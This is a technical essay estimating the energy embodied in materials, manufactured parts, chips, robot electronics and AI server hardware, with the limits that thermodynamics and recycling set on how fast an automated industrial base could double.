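Making cement doesn't require separating a metal from oxygen, so it takes only about 3 to 4 MJ/kg, mostly to heat limestone until it gives off carbon dioxide. Concrete is mostly sand and gravel, so it takes less than 1 MJ/kg. Common plastics such as polyethylene take around 80 MJ/kg of primary energy, but more than half of that is the heating value of the oil or gas that becomes the plastic. A base without oil or gas that made plastic from carbon dioxide and water would have to supply at least that much energy itself.

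### Why copper needs energy at all

The chemical minimum for copper is below zero, because copper ore usually contains copper sulfides, and burning the sulfur releases more energy than separating it from the copper takes. In the simplest case, splitting a mole of the mineral chalcocite (Cu₂S) takes 86 kJ, but turning its sulfur into sulfur dioxide releases 300 kJ. The net release is 214 kJ for 127 grams of copper, which makes the minimum −1.7 MJ/kg. Turning the sulfur dioxide into sulfuric acid, as many smelters do, releases still more. Modern copper smelters get much of their heat by burning the ore's own sulfur.

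Binder puts the energy for copper at 37 MJ/kg with current methods. Much of this goes into handling rock. A typical ore now contains about 0.5 percent copper, so a mine must dig up, crush and grind 200 kg of rock to get 1 kg of metal. The mill grinds the rock to a fine powder because the copper minerals occur as tiny grains scattered through it. It then mixes the powder with water and blows air through the mixture, and the copper minerals stick to the bubbles and float to the top.

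The thermodynamic minimum energy for separating such a dilute mixture is at most about 0.25 MJ per kilogram of copper. The rest of the energy is used to break stone, and nearly all of that becomes heat instead of creating new surfaces.

The energy for handling rock depends on the amount of rock, so it rises as ore grades fall. If *r* is the energy for mining and grinding a kilogram of rock, *G* is the fraction of copper in the ore, and *s* is the energy for smelting and refining a kilogram of copper, then

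energy per kilogram of copper = *r*/*G* + *s*.

Suppose *r* is 0.12 MJ and *s* is 13 MJ, plausible values that reproduce Binder's total at a grade of 0.5 percent. Copper from 1 percent ore would then take 25 MJ/kg to produce, copper from 0.25 percent ore 61 MJ/kg, and copper from 0.1 percent ore 133 MJ/kg. These estimates are probably too low for the poorest ores, because they often have smaller mineral grains and need finer grinding, and because mills fail to recover some of the copper.

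*Energy limitations on materials availability* argues that people frequently overlook the energy needed to extract a material from its ore, though this energy often determines the material's availability. But that depends heavily on the material. Good iron ore is about 60 percent iron. If the grade fell to 30 percent, the same value of *r* would add only 0.2 MJ per kilogram of iron. Falling grades therefore matter much more for copper, nickel and other scarce metals than for the iron and aluminum that make up most of a machine's metal.

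### How much room for improvement is left

The table below compares the minimum with current practice, in MJ of delivered energy per kilogram. The values for copper and silicon are rougher than those for steel and aluminum.

| Material | Thermodynamic minimum | Best practice | Average or typical practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel from ore | 6.6 | about 15 | 24 (27 with raw materials) |
| Aluminum from bauxite | 29 | about 70 | 80 to 85 |
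| Copper from sulfide ore | below 0 | depends on the ore | about 37 |
| Metallurgical-grade silicon | 30 | about 70 | about 75 |
| Polysilicon | 30 | – | about 280 |
| Single-crystal silicon | 30 | – | about 390 |

Binder made a much broader comparison between the embodied energies of 123 materials, taken from a standard engineering database, and the minimum energies calculated from thermochemical tables. Most of the minimums are between a few and a few tens of MJ/kg, and 11 are negative. Most of the embodied energies are well above the minimums, but Binder warns that the gap looks larger than it is because the database counts primary energy.

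In delivered energy, average aluminum production uses about 2.8 times the minimum. Counting each megajoule of the smelter's electricity as 2.5 MJ of fuel raises the ratio to more than five. The extra energy is lost in power plants, so a better smelter could not reduce it.

According to Binder, the world's most efficient iron and aluminum production uses no more than about twice the minimum energy the chemistry requires, and this ratio has barely changed despite decades of engineering effort. Materials with a wider gap are not necessarily easier to improve. Titanium production uses far more energy than its chemistry requires, but every attempt to replace the standard process has failed.

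The energy used per kilogram of steel fell 58 percent, from about 50 MJ in the 1960s to 20.95 MJ in 2024, according to worldsteel, but it had already reached 20.10 MJ by 2007. The yearly data in worldsteel's *Sustainability Indicators Report 2025* (2025) show a low of 19.53 MJ in 2018 and a rise to 21.30 MJ in 2023. These figures average steel made from ore and steel made from scrap, so a shift between the two can hide changes in plant efficiency. Still, the data show no sign of another halving.

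The energy used to refine alumina fell by a quarter between 2010 and 2019, from 14.3 to 10.7 MJ per kilogram of alumina. Refining accounts for only about a quarter of the energy in aluminum, so this reduced the total by about 7 MJ per kilogram of aluminum, or less than a tenth.

In 2013, Gutowski and Sahni's team asked whether the world could halve the energy it uses to make materials while doubling production by 2050, which would require using 75 percent less energy per kilogram. They considered four strategies, regardless of cost: using the best available technology everywhere, adopting cutting-edge technology, recycling as much as possible, and improving recycling itself. MIT News reported that together these would cut energy per kilogram by only about 50 percent, because the best technologies for the five main materials are already approaching their thermodynamic limits.

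Even a 50 percent reduction would at most halve the energy-limited doubling time, for example from one year to six months. Getting much below that would require using less material per watt or per machine, or choosing materials that take less energy.

### Why scrap helps so little

Two of those four strategies rely on recycling, which saves a lot of energy where scrap is available. Recycled aluminum takes 5 percent of the energy of new aluminum, according to the World Economic Forum, because melting metal takes much less energy than separating it from oxygen. Melting steel scrap also avoids the most energy-intensive step in steelmaking.

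A fast-growing industry has very little scrap because almost all its equipment is new. If all equipment lasts exactly *T* years and production grows at a rate *g*, today's scrap comes from equipment made *T* years ago, when production was smaller by a factor of *e*^(*gT*). Scrap can therefore supply at most a fraction *e*^(−*gT*) of the material for current production.

If production grows 2 percent a year and equipment lasts ten years, scrap from retired equipment can supply at most 82 percent of the metal needed. If the industry doubles every year, production grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, over those ten years, and scrap can supply only about 0.1 percent. Even perfect recycling would then reduce the average energy for aluminum by about 0.1 percent.

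Equipment doesn't all last equally long, though. If a tenth of it fails each year regardless of age, the average lifetime is still ten years, but the scrap includes many machines that failed while nearly new. Scrap's share of the metal supply becomes *d*/(*g* + *d*), where *d* is the yearly wear rate from the growth formula. For *d* = 0.1 and yearly doubling, this is about 13 percent. Real equipment probably falls between this case and one where every machine lasts equally long. Either way, at least seven-eighths of the metal has to come from ore.

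Short-lived equipment would also provide more scrap. If solar panels lasted only one year in a base that doubled every year, old panels could supply half the material for new ones. But if the base doubled every month, they could supply only about 0.02 percent.

A young industry could also melt down old cars, ships and buildings that it did not make. This could save a lot of energy at first, but once the industry is as large as the stock of scrap, melting down all of that stock would provide material for only one more doubling. *Energy limitations on materials availability* concludes that recycling can only partly reduce the energy needed to make materials.

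The worldwide average of 21 MJ/kg for steel is too low for a fast-growing industrial base using today's methods, because it includes steel made from scrap that such a base would not have. A better starting point is the 27 MJ/kg for steel made from ore, which includes the energy used to produce its raw materials.

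## From refined material to finished machine

The 27 MJ/kg for steel from ore covers only raw steel. Factories must then shape the steel, harden it, coat it and join it to other parts, and much of it becomes scrap in the process. The energy multiplier is the embodied energy of a finished machine divided by that of the refined materials it contains, so it accounts for both the processing and the scrap.

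### Energy for shaping and assembly

Casting starts with melting. *Thermodynamic Analysis of Resources Used in Manufacturing Processes* (Gutowski and Sekulic, 2011) gives 2.1 to 3.6 MJ per kilogram for the electric induction furnaces that melt iron in foundries. The iron absorbs about 1.3 MJ of this. The rest escapes through the furnace walls and into the water that cools the coils, and a furnace kept hot over an idle weekend wastes the most. Later steps add to the total. *Effect of Energy Efficiencies on Embodied Emissions* (Aliko, Larsson and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy for turning aluminum ingots into finished car wheels at 33 MJ/kg, including melting, die casting, heat treatment and machining.

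Rolling takes little energy. *Going on a metal diet* (Allwood, Cullen and colleagues, 2011) gives an embodied energy of 18 MJ/kg for liquid steel and about 23 MJ/kg for a finished I-beam. A tenth of the metal ends up as scrap, which accounts for 2 MJ/kg of the increase, so casting, rolling and trimming the beam take about 3 MJ/kg.

In forging, a press or hammer shapes hot metal, and most of the energy goes into heating it. Steel absorbs about 0.8 MJ/kg as it heats to 1,200 °C. If a third of the furnace's energy reaches the metal, forging takes around 2.4 MJ/kg. Heat treatment at 850 °C would take a little under 2 MJ/kg on the same assumption.

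Gutowski and Sekulic list 0.26 to 1.15 MJ per kilogram of steel removed by machining, measured at the motor that drives the cutting tool. But on one car maker's machining line, cutting used at most 14.8 percent of the electricity, and pumps, controls and other equipment used the rest. If that share is typical, machining steel takes at least 2 to 8 MJ of electricity per kilogram removed.

Final assembly of a car takes about 5 MJ per kilogram of car, according to Aliko and colleagues. Much of this is for painting. The U.S. EPA's 2007 report *Energy Trends* attributes 27 to 50 percent of the electricity in car assembly plants to painting and only 9 to 11 percent to welding. At those shares, painting would take 1.4 to 2.5 MJ per kilogram of car, plus the fuel for the drying ovens.

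### Scrap and the energy multiplier

Let *E* be the energy embodied in a kilogram of refined material, *y* the yield (the fraction of the material that ends up in the product), and *p* the energy for processing and factory overhead per kilogram of product. Then

energy per kilogram of product = *E*/*y* + *p*, and energy multiplier = 1/*y* + *p*/*E*.

Suppose steel embodies 25 MJ/kg, 60 percent of it ends up in the product, and processing and overhead take 10 MJ per kilogram of product. Each kilogram of product then needs 1.67 kg of steel, which embodies 41.7 MJ. Processing and overhead bring the total to about 52 MJ/kg, a multiplier of about 2.1 over the 25 MJ/kg for steel.

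This calculation gives no energy credit for the scrap, though a factory can send it back to be melted. If melting takes 3 MJ/kg, melting the 0.67 kg of scrap takes 2 MJ and replaces steel that would have taken 16.7 MJ to make. The total falls to 37 MJ/kg and the multiplier to about 1.5.

A fast-growing industry could claim nearly all of this credit because offcuts, unlike scrap from worn-out machines, grow in proportion to current output and could return to the furnace within weeks. The delay would matter only if the industry doubled in weeks. A more practical difficulty is that scrap from parts factories often contains cutting oil and a mixture of alloys, as Allwood and colleagues point out. An industry that owned the whole supply chain could more easily keep its scrap clean and sorted.

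Allwood and colleagues estimate that 74 percent of liquid steel and 59 percent of liquid aluminum worldwide end up in products. Eliminating all manufacturing scrap would reduce demand for liquid steel by 26 percent but save only 11 percent of the energy used to make it. For aluminum, demand would fall by 41 percent and energy use by only 4 percent. The energy savings are small because less scrap means less recycled metal, so the same amount of metal still has to come from ore.

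Making products lighter reduces the need for ore. Allwood and colleagues think better design could cut metal use by up to a third without loss of performance. Designers now use more metal than they need, partly because standard parts are cheaper to make and install, and partly because a part that breaks costs far more than one that is too heavy. *Cut the scrap* (2025) counts this excess as scrap, along with offcuts and metal whose strength goes unused, and concludes that industry wastes up to 80 percent of steel and 90 percent of aluminum in these ways. If AI made design work cheap, an automated industry could tailor many more parts to their loads. But *Cut the scrap* cautions that new methods will help only if they work in high-throughput processes, since making every part differently would lose economies of scale.

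### Multipliers for real products

The table gives multipliers for several products, derived from the data of Allwood and colleagues and Aliko and colleagues. The first four multipliers are calculated as if scrap were worthless.

| Product | Refined material (MJ/kg) | Finished part (MJ/kg) | Energy multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel I-beam | 18 | 23 | 1.3 |
| Steel car door panel | 18 | almost 55 | 3 |
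| Aluminum drinks can | 168 | about 260 | about 1.5 |
| Aluminum aircraft wing panel | 168 | over 2,200 | 13 |
| Cast aluminum wheel | 200 | 233 | 1.2 |
| Plastic car door trim | 83 | 96 | 1.2 |

The wheel's multiplier is probably too low for a self-sufficient industry. The 200 MJ/kg figure for aluminum is more than twice the delivered energy needed for refining and smelting, which suggests that the underlying studies counted primary energy. Using delivered energy of 80 to 85 MJ/kg for the metal and the same 33 MJ/kg for making the wheel, the multiplier is 1.4.

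The door panel and the I-beam start as the same liquid steel. The panel has more than twice the embodied energy per kilogram because only half of the liquid steel reaches the car. Door panels fit together poorly on a sheet, so cutting them out leaves a lot of scrap between them, and a press then removes the window opening and trims the edges. The sheet also goes through more steps than the beam, including cold rolling and galvanizing (coating with zinc). These steps and the stamping take about 9.5 MJ per kilogram of liquid steel, or 19 MJ per kilogram of panel.

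Making other body parts wastes slightly less metal. *Yield improvement opportunities for manufacturing automotive sheet metal components* estimates from an industry study that car makers lose 44 percent of their sheet metal as scrap. If steel from ore takes 27 MJ/kg and processing takes the same energy per kilogram of liquid steel as for the door panel, a car body would embody about 65 MJ/kg, a multiplier of 2.4. Remelting the scrap would reduce this to about 46 MJ/kg and a multiplier of 1.7.

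An electric motor probably resembles the car body more than the beam, since its core is a stack of thin, punched steel sheets. A machine tool, such as a lathe or milling machine, has a heavy cast-iron frame and a few precise moving parts. If nine-tenths of its mass had a multiplier of 1.5 and the other tenth a multiplier of 6, the average would be about 2, assuming the metals embody similar energy per kilogram.

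### Factory overhead

Factories also use energy for heating, lighting, ventilation and compressed air. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Manufacturing Energy and Carbon Footprint* (2021) estimates that makers of cars, aircraft and other transportation equipment use about two-fifths of their on-site energy outside production processes. The EPA reports that lighting and climate control take 26 to 36 percent of the electricity in car assembly plants, and compressed air another 9 to 14 percent.

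Sullivan, Burnham and Wang (2013), in *Model for the Part Manufacturing and Vehicle Assembly Component*, treat overhead separately from shaping. Their model has one term that grows with the car's mass and another that is the same for every car. For a conventional car, the two terms total 34 GJ, or about 21 MJ/kg if the car weighs 1,600 kg. This was at the high end of published estimates, but Sullivan and colleagues considered it somewhat low because they lacked data on overhead in the factories that supply parts.

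Overhead per vehicle depends heavily on how many vehicles a plant makes. In 2006, the University of Michigan's IAC, a center that audits factories' energy use, assessed an Indiana assembly plant that made 20,000 vehicles a year. The plant used 47 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and about 236,000 GJ of gas, or 20 GJ of energy per vehicle. The figure from Aliko and colleagues implies only 8 GJ for assembling a 1,600 kg car. The Indiana plant produced vehicles for 2,040 hours a year, less than a quarter of the time, and its building presumably needed some heat and power during the rest.

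### Why faster processes use less energy per kilogram

Individual machines have overhead too. Gutowski and Sekulic compared the energy use of 26 manufacturing processes, from melting iron to depositing thin films on silicon. They describe each process with a simple equation:

energy per kilogram = *W*/*m* + *k*.

Here *W* is the power the equipment draws when it is ready but idle, *m* is the mass it processes per unit of time, and *k* is the extra energy needed to process each kilogram. For a milling machine, *W* runs the coolant pump, hydraulics and computer, while *k* is the energy for cutting. For a furnace, *W* replaces the heat that leaks out, and *k* heats each kilogram of metal.

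Many of the machines draw between 5 and 50 kW, but their throughput varies by about ten orders of magnitude, so their energy use per kilogram also varies enormously. A machine with an idle power of 10 kW and a *k* of 1 MJ/kg uses 4.6 MJ/kg at 10 kg an hour, 361 MJ/kg at 100 grams an hour, and about 36,000 MJ/kg at one gram an hour.

Above roughly 10 kg an hour, the curve flattens, and most processes use between 1 and 10 MJ/kg. The lower figure is close to the energy needed to heat and melt iron or aluminum. Large furnaces draw megawatts but fall within this range because they process so much metal. The other extreme includes methods such as spark drilling, which makes fine cooling channels in turbine blades, and the slow growth of oxide layers on silicon chips.

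Mass production would therefore save energy mainly in slow processes. A factory that went from making a thousand robots a year to a million could replace slow, general-purpose machines with fast, specialized ones, and might cut the energy for some parts tenfold or more. It would save little on rolled beams and large castings, which already come from high-throughput plants. Faster machines also can't reduce *k* unless they work differently.

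These figures cover only electricity used by the equipment itself. For injection molding, which squirts molten plastic into a mold, Gutowski and Sekulic found an average of about 3 MJ/kg. Counting the fuel burned at the power plant raises this to 10 MJ/kg, and including the machines that mix and dry the plastic beforehand raises it to about 20 MJ/kg, which agrees with other published estimates. A base that runs on its own electricity would use about 6 MJ/kg for the same steps.

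### Precision parts and round-the-clock production

Precision parts can embody many times more energy than bulk parts because their makers cut away more metal and work more slowly. The wing panel in the table loses about 90 percent of its aluminum plate to machining. Remelting all the scrap would reduce the panel's embodied energy from over 2,200 MJ/kg to roughly 400, if recycling takes 5 percent of the energy needed to make new aluminum. The fuel saved by a lighter wing justifies the waste, but a stationary factory robot would gain much less from such a part.

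For parts that need a long time on a machine, machining can add more energy than scrap does if the scrap is remelted. Suppose a steel part keeps only 20 percent of its original metal and each finished kilogram spends two hours on a 10 kW grinder. The steel embodies 125 MJ and the grinding takes 72 MJ, for a total of 197 MJ/kg and a multiplier of almost 8. Remelting the scrap reduces the total to 109 MJ/kg, and grinding accounts for two-thirds of that. Grinding twice as fast at the same power would then save 36 MJ/kg, while eliminating the scrap would save only 12 MJ/kg.

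Round-the-clock operation would reduce the energy that factories use while idle. If half of the Indiana plant's 20 GJ per vehicle went to fixed overhead, running four times as many hours and making four times as many vehicles would cut the total to 12.5 GJ per vehicle. A plant without human workers might also need less heating and lighting, though paint shops and precision machines would still need a controlled climate.

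A fast-growing industry would benefit more from needing fewer factories. In the earlier example of an industry that doubles within a year, the robot plant's own embodied energy added 6 GJ to each of the 1,000 robots it made. If that plant had been working a single shift, running it day and night could raise its output to about 4,000 robots a year and reduce the addition to 1.5 GJ. This would save 4.5 GJ per robot, three-quarters of the energy embodied in the robot itself. In practice the saving would be smaller, because machines need maintenance and wear out sooner when they run more. Smelters and steelworks would also gain little, since most of them already run day and night.

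## Energy in chips, sensors and control electronics

Microchips embody far more energy per kilogram than any other machine part because chip factories (fabs) use powerful equipment to process very little mass. *The environmental impact of IC chip manufacturing* (Rolin, 2025) gives typical power ratings of 5 to 50 kW for a fab's machines, about the same as for many machines that shape metal. But a modern wafer, the silicon disc on which a fab builds chips, weighs only about 130 grams and goes through hundreds of steps.

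### Where the energy goes

*The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip* (Williams, Ayres and Heller, 2002) estimates that making a 2-gram memory chip and running it for four years takes 1.6 kg of fossil fuels and 72 grams of chemicals.

Making a chip starts with a silicon wafer. With the methods of the 1990s, producing wafers took 2,130 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per kilogram, or about 7,700 MJ/kg, roughly 20 times today's figure for a silicon crystal. Much of this energy went into silicon that never became a wafer. The energy used per kilogram of output at each of the five steps from quartz to wafer adds up to 803 kWh, but each step lost material, so a kilogram of wafers required 9.4 kg of raw silicon.

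The fab then builds the circuits in layers. For each layer it typically deposits a thin film, projects a pattern onto it through a mask, etches away the unwanted parts and cleans the wafer. Williams and colleagues found that several sources gave similar figures for the electricity used in this stage, about 1.5 kWh per square centimeter of wafer. That is more than four times the 0.34 kWh/cm² used to make the wafer itself.

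Much of that electricity never reaches the machines that process wafers. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so fabs filter their air constantly, and they also remove the heat from their equipment. In one breakdown from around 2002, processing machines used 35 percent of the electricity, ventilation 26 percent and chilling 20 percent. Gallagher (2025), in *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing*, estimates that 40 to 50 percent still goes to uses other than processing.

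Some equipment uses energy even on standby. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC kept its backup waste-gas cleaning units heated to 700 to 1,000 °C in case the main units failed. According to TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*, putting 2,444 of these units in sleep mode saved 85 million kWh.

Each square centimeter of wafer also required about 20 liters of purified water and 45 grams of chemicals. Williams and colleagues estimated 1.45 MJ/cm² for the chemicals, but they had energy data only for ordinary industrial grades, and chipmaking needs much purer ones. If purifying the chemicals took as much energy per kilogram as making and distilling trichlorosilane, the figure would be about 8 MJ/cm².

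With the lower figure for chemicals, the total is about 10 MJ of delivered energy per square centimeter, including 1 MJ of fuel burned at the fab and 0.34 kWh of electricity for sealing the chips in their packages.

### From a wafer to a circuit board

The memory chip has an area of 1.2 cm² but uses 1.6 cm² of wafer, because some chips fail and the round wafer has unusable edges. It therefore embodies about 17 MJ of delivered energy, or 41 MJ counting the fuel burned in power plants.

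The embodied energy per kilogram depends on what is weighed along with the chips. Suppose eight of these chips sit on a circuit board that weighs 160 grams, including the chips, and the rest of the board embodies 200 MJ/kg. An aluminum case at 120 MJ/kg brings the total weight to 1 kg.

| What is weighed | Mass | Embodied energy (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon in one chip | 0.19 g | 86,000 |
| One packaged chip | 2 g | 8,300 |
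| Circuit board with eight chips | 160 g | 1,000 |
| Controller in its case | 1 kg | 260 |

The figure varies by a factor of more than 300 between rows, even though the chips are the same. Farhang Shadman, who directed a research center partly funded by the chip industry, told Salon (2002) that weight was not a logical basis for judging a chip's environmental impact. This objection also applies to energy, because a fab's energy use depends on how much wafer area it processes and how many layers it builds. Silicon area is therefore a better starting point than weight.

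Rejected chips make large chips especially expensive. Rolin assumes 0.15 defects per square centimeter and a standard formula for the share of chips that work:

yield = [(1 − *e*^(−*AD*)) / (*AD*)]²,

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit area. About 86 percent of 1 cm² chips would work, but only a third of 8.1 cm² chips, roughly the size of the largest AI processors. If processing a 300 mm wafer takes 2,000 kWh, each working small chip takes about 3.6 kWh and each working large one about 95 kWh. The large chip has eight times the area but takes 26 times the energy. In practice the difference is smaller, since manufacturers can sell some faulty chips with the damaged parts switched off.

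### Newer processes use more energy per wafer

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometers, which no longer matches the size of any part of the chip. The Belgian research center imec models the energy and materials that a typical fab would use for each generation. It usually publishes the results as carbon emissions, but some of its presentations give enough detail to calculate the electricity use.

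Gallagher, Ragnarsson and Rolin (2024), in *Climate-aware semiconductor manufacturing and what that means to lithography*, put a 3-nanometer wafer at 1,420 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, with 72 percent from electricity. At their stated 0.509 kg per kWh, that is about 2,000 kWh. Rolin attributes about 460 of the 816 kg for a 28-nanometer wafer to running the fab's machines, cooling, utilities and buildings. At 0.5 kg per kWh, this comes to about 900 kWh. (It is slightly too high, because the cooling figure includes leaks of greenhouse gases.)

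| Wafers | Energy per 300 mm wafer (kWh) | Energy per cm² (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s, typical | – | 1.5 |
| 28 nm, imec model | about 900 | 1.3 |
| 3 nm, imec model | about 2,000 | 2.8 |
| TSMC average, 2025 | about 2,060 | 2.9 |

The last row divides TSMC's total energy use of 30,990 million kWh by the 15.02 million wafers listed in Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* (2026), an investor data page. TSMC makes many older chips, so its average energy per wafer should be below the figure for 3-nanometer wafers. But its energy total also includes natural gas, research, some packaging and new fabs not yet running at full output.

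In 2020, imec projected that electricity use per wafer would rise by a factor of 3.46 between the 28- and 2-nanometer generations, mainly because newer chips need more manufacturing steps. Its later figures suggest that electricity use has only about doubled. imec (2025) gives around 1,600 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent for a 2-nanometer wafer, with up to 60 percent from electricity. At 0.509 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh, the wafer would take up to about 1,900 kWh of electricity to make.

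Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints finer patterns, limits the increase in energy use. Its machines draw about ten times as much power as the previous type, but one exposure can replace several rounds of printing and etching. imec calculated that a machine had to process at least 110 wafers an hour to use no more electricity than the most elaborate older method.

Each layer also takes more energy than it used to. TSMC used 25.9 kWh per layer on a 300 mm wafer in 2021 and 34.7 kWh in 2025, after a peak of 40.5 kWh in 2023. But a process can become more efficient with practice. TSMC's 3-nanometer process made 50 percent more layers per kilowatt-hour in its second year of mass production than in its first.

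The energy needed to make each transistor has fallen greatly because more of them now fit on each square centimeter, but imec expected this improvement to level off at 3 and 2 nanometers. A robot maker therefore benefits from newer processes if it needs a fixed amount of computing, but not if it uses a more powerful chip of the same area.

All these figures leave out the energy used to build fabs and their equipment. As with the robot plant in the earlier example, this energy would add more to each product in a fast-growing industry. TSMC reported 13.3 million tonnes of emissions from its own gases and electricity in 2025. Its purchases of equipment and other capital goods appear to have added at least 10 million tonnes.

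### Motor drives, position sensors and cameras

Most of the chips in a robot are much simpler than an AI processor. Every powered joint has a motor drive, which uses power transistors to switch the battery's current through the motor's coils in sequence. Most of the drive's weight is copper, aluminum, plastic and capacitors, so it embodies much less energy per kilogram than a computer board.

Rolin lists power electronics as a future addition to imec's model, so the energy for power transistors has to be estimated more roughly. If a power transistor needs ten patterned layers, a 300 mm wafer would take about 350 kWh at TSMC's average of 34.7 kWh per layer. That is 0.5 kWh/cm², less than half the figure for a 28-nanometer chip.

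A magnetic position sensor measures the angle of a robot's joint. A small magnet turns with the shaft, and a chip of a few square millimeters detects the direction of the magnet's field. A camera contains a larger chip. Many designs bond a light-sensitive layer to a second chip that processes the signal, which doubles the silicon for the same image area.

Manufacturers often make such chips on older production lines with 200 mm wafers. TSMC's assessments since 2014 put emissions from making these wafers at 323 to 431 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent each, or 1.0 to 1.4 kg/cm². The range for its 300 mm wafers from the 16- to 90-nanometer generations is 1.1 to 1.7 kg/cm². TSMC doesn't report how much of these emissions came from electricity, so there is no reliable way to convert them to energy. Still, the similar ranges suggest that a 28-nanometer wafer is a reasonable stand-in for both.

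Small control chips may take less. *A Life-Cycle Energy and Inventory Analysis of Adiabatic Quantum-Flux-Parametron Circuits* (2023) compares an experimental superconducting processor with a conventional one, which takes 0.25 kWh (0.9 MJ) to make and package. Thirty of these conventional chips, one for each joint of a robot, would embody only 27 MJ.

### Electronics in one robot

In this example, a 60 kg humanoid robot has 30 powered joints, two position sensors per joint, six cameras and its own computer. Its electronics are assumed to include about 130 grams of packaged chips and 2 kg of bare boards, connectors and other components, for a total of 2.1 kg.

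The estimate below uses 13 MJ per square centimeter of working silicon for most of the chips, based on imec's electricity figure for 28-nanometer wafers, the older figures for everything else, and the loss of a quarter of each wafer. The main processor is a 4 cm² chip made with a 3-nanometer process. The memory area is based on 1.9 gigabytes per square centimeter, the density used in the model in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026).

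| Part | Silicon (cm²) | Embodied energy (MJ) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 motor drives | 30 | 390 |
| 60 magnetic position sensors | 3 | 40 |
| 6 cameras | 3 | 40 |
| Battery control and voltage conversion | 5 | 65 |
| Memory, 64 gigabytes | 34 | 440 |
| Main processor | 4 | 130 |
| Boards, connectors and other components | – | 400 |
| Total | 79 | about 1,500 |

The silicon areas and the 200 MJ/kg for boards are assumptions. On these numbers, electronics make up 3.5 percent of the robot's weight but a quarter of its embodied energy, if the robot's total is the 6 GJ used earlier. The main processor, the only chip that needs a leading-edge fab, accounts for less than a tenth of the electronics' embodied energy.

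The total could plausibly be between 1.1 and 2.2 GJ. The low end assumes the chips in the first four rows need no more energy per square centimeter than the small conventional processor. The high end assumes purifying the chemicals takes as much energy as purifying trichlorosilane. The electronics would make up between a fifth and a little over a third of the 6 GJ.

### A share of a data-center server

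A robot could instead do most of its computing in a data center. Recent life-cycle studies of AI hardware mostly report carbon rather than energy, and they differ in how much of the server they include. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor card, Morand and colleagues estimate 225 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, while Nvidia estimates 164 kg. The estimates differ mainly in memory, to which Morand and colleagues attribute 176 kg and Nvidia 68 kg.

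Adding the server raises the figure considerably. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers a French supercomputer whose servers each hold four H100s. It takes Nvidia's 164 kg for each card and adds a quarter of the 1,400 kg for the rest of the server, for a total of 514 kg per card. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, gives 886 kg for an H100 and an eighth of its server. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) reports 386 to 1,101 kg, including server manufacturing, for several versions of Google's AI chips.

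These totals mix electricity from different grids with process gases and materials, so dividing them by one carbon intensity would not give a reliable energy figure. Silicon area gives a better estimate. The model of Morand and colleagues implies that an H100 contains about 8 cm² of processor and 51 cm² of memory. If these take the same energy per square centimeter as the robot's main processor and memory, then after allowing for the lower yield of a large chip, they embody about 1.2 GJ, more than half of it in the memory.

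A different calculation gives a similar answer. Greenpeace, in a report covered by the Taipei Times (2025), estimated that making AI chips in Taiwan used 375.8 million kWh in 2024, up to 38 percent of the world total, which was therefore at least 990 million kWh. Nvidia sold roughly 3 million AI cards in the year to September 2024, judging by Morand and colleagues' calculation of the cards' emissions. Dividing the world total by the number of cards gives 330 kWh, or 1.2 GJ, per card. The close match is partly luck, since the periods differ and other companies also sell AI chips.

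The French supercomputer gives an idea of how much the rest of a data center adds. Servers account for only about a third of its 2,169 tonnes of manufacturing emissions, while storage, cooling and power equipment account for the rest. Emissions for the whole installation come to about 1,490 kg per H100, nine times the figure for the card alone. If embodied energy rises in the same proportion, the total is about 11 GJ per H100. This estimate is rough because pipes and transformers have a different ratio of energy to carbon than chips do.

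If ten robots shared one H100, each robot's share of the embodied energy would be 1.1 GJ, or 18 percent of the 6 GJ embodied in the robot itself. This share is about twice the energy embodied in the onboard memory and processor it would replace. If a robot needed a whole H100, the data-center equipment would embody almost twice as much energy as the robot's body.

Running the server soon takes more energy than making it did. At its full power of 700 watts, an H100 uses 60 MJ a day, so in 20 days it uses as much energy as its chips embody. It would use the full 11 GJ in about six months, not counting electricity for the rest of the server or for cooling.

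## Two ways of counting embodied energy, and what each misses

Most of the embodied energy figures so far come from adding up the energy used at each step in a supply chain, and some steps are usually missing, such as purifying the chemicals used to make chips. The minimum doubling time is proportional to *S*, the energy embodied in the whole industrial base, so if an estimate of *S* misses a fifth of the energy, the true minimum is 25 percent longer than the calculated one.

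### Adding up the steps

In process-based accounting, an analyst draws a boundary around part of the supply chain, lists the steps inside it, and adds up the measured energy for each. For a steel gear, the list might include the mine, the blast furnace, the forge and the grinder. Analysts usually collect their own data for the steps closest to the product and take the rest from a database such as ecoinvent, which covers thousands of processes. With data this specific, they can distinguish the energy used to make a forged gear from that used to make a cast one.

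But the forge also buys lubricants, spare parts, software and insurance, and each of those suppliers has its own suppliers. *Hybrid LCA for sustainable transitions* (Hagenaars, Heijungs and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inputs that analysts know about but have no data for from inputs that never occur to them, such as research. The truncation error is the energy left outside the boundary. It always makes the total too low, so it doesn't average out across a machine's many parts.

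### Energy per dollar

Input-output accounting starts from national tables of what each industry buys from every other. Let *d* be the list of energy each industry uses directly per dollar of output, and let *A* be the table of purchases, also per dollar of output. The total energy per dollar, *e*, is the energy used on site plus the energy embodied in purchases:

*e* = *d* + *eA*, so *e* = *d*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹.

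*I* is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. The solution is also the sum of an endless series:

*e* = *d* + *dA* + *dA*² + *dA*³ + …

The first term is the energy used on site, the second is the energy direct suppliers use, the third is the energy their suppliers use, and so on.

Suppose every dollar of output requires 50 cents of inputs from suppliers, and every industry uses the same on-site energy, *d*, per dollar of output. The total energy per dollar is then *d*(1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 2*d*. Counting only on-site energy captures half of that total. Including one tier of suppliers brings the count to 1.5*d*, or 75 percent of the total, and including a second tier brings it to 87.5 percent.

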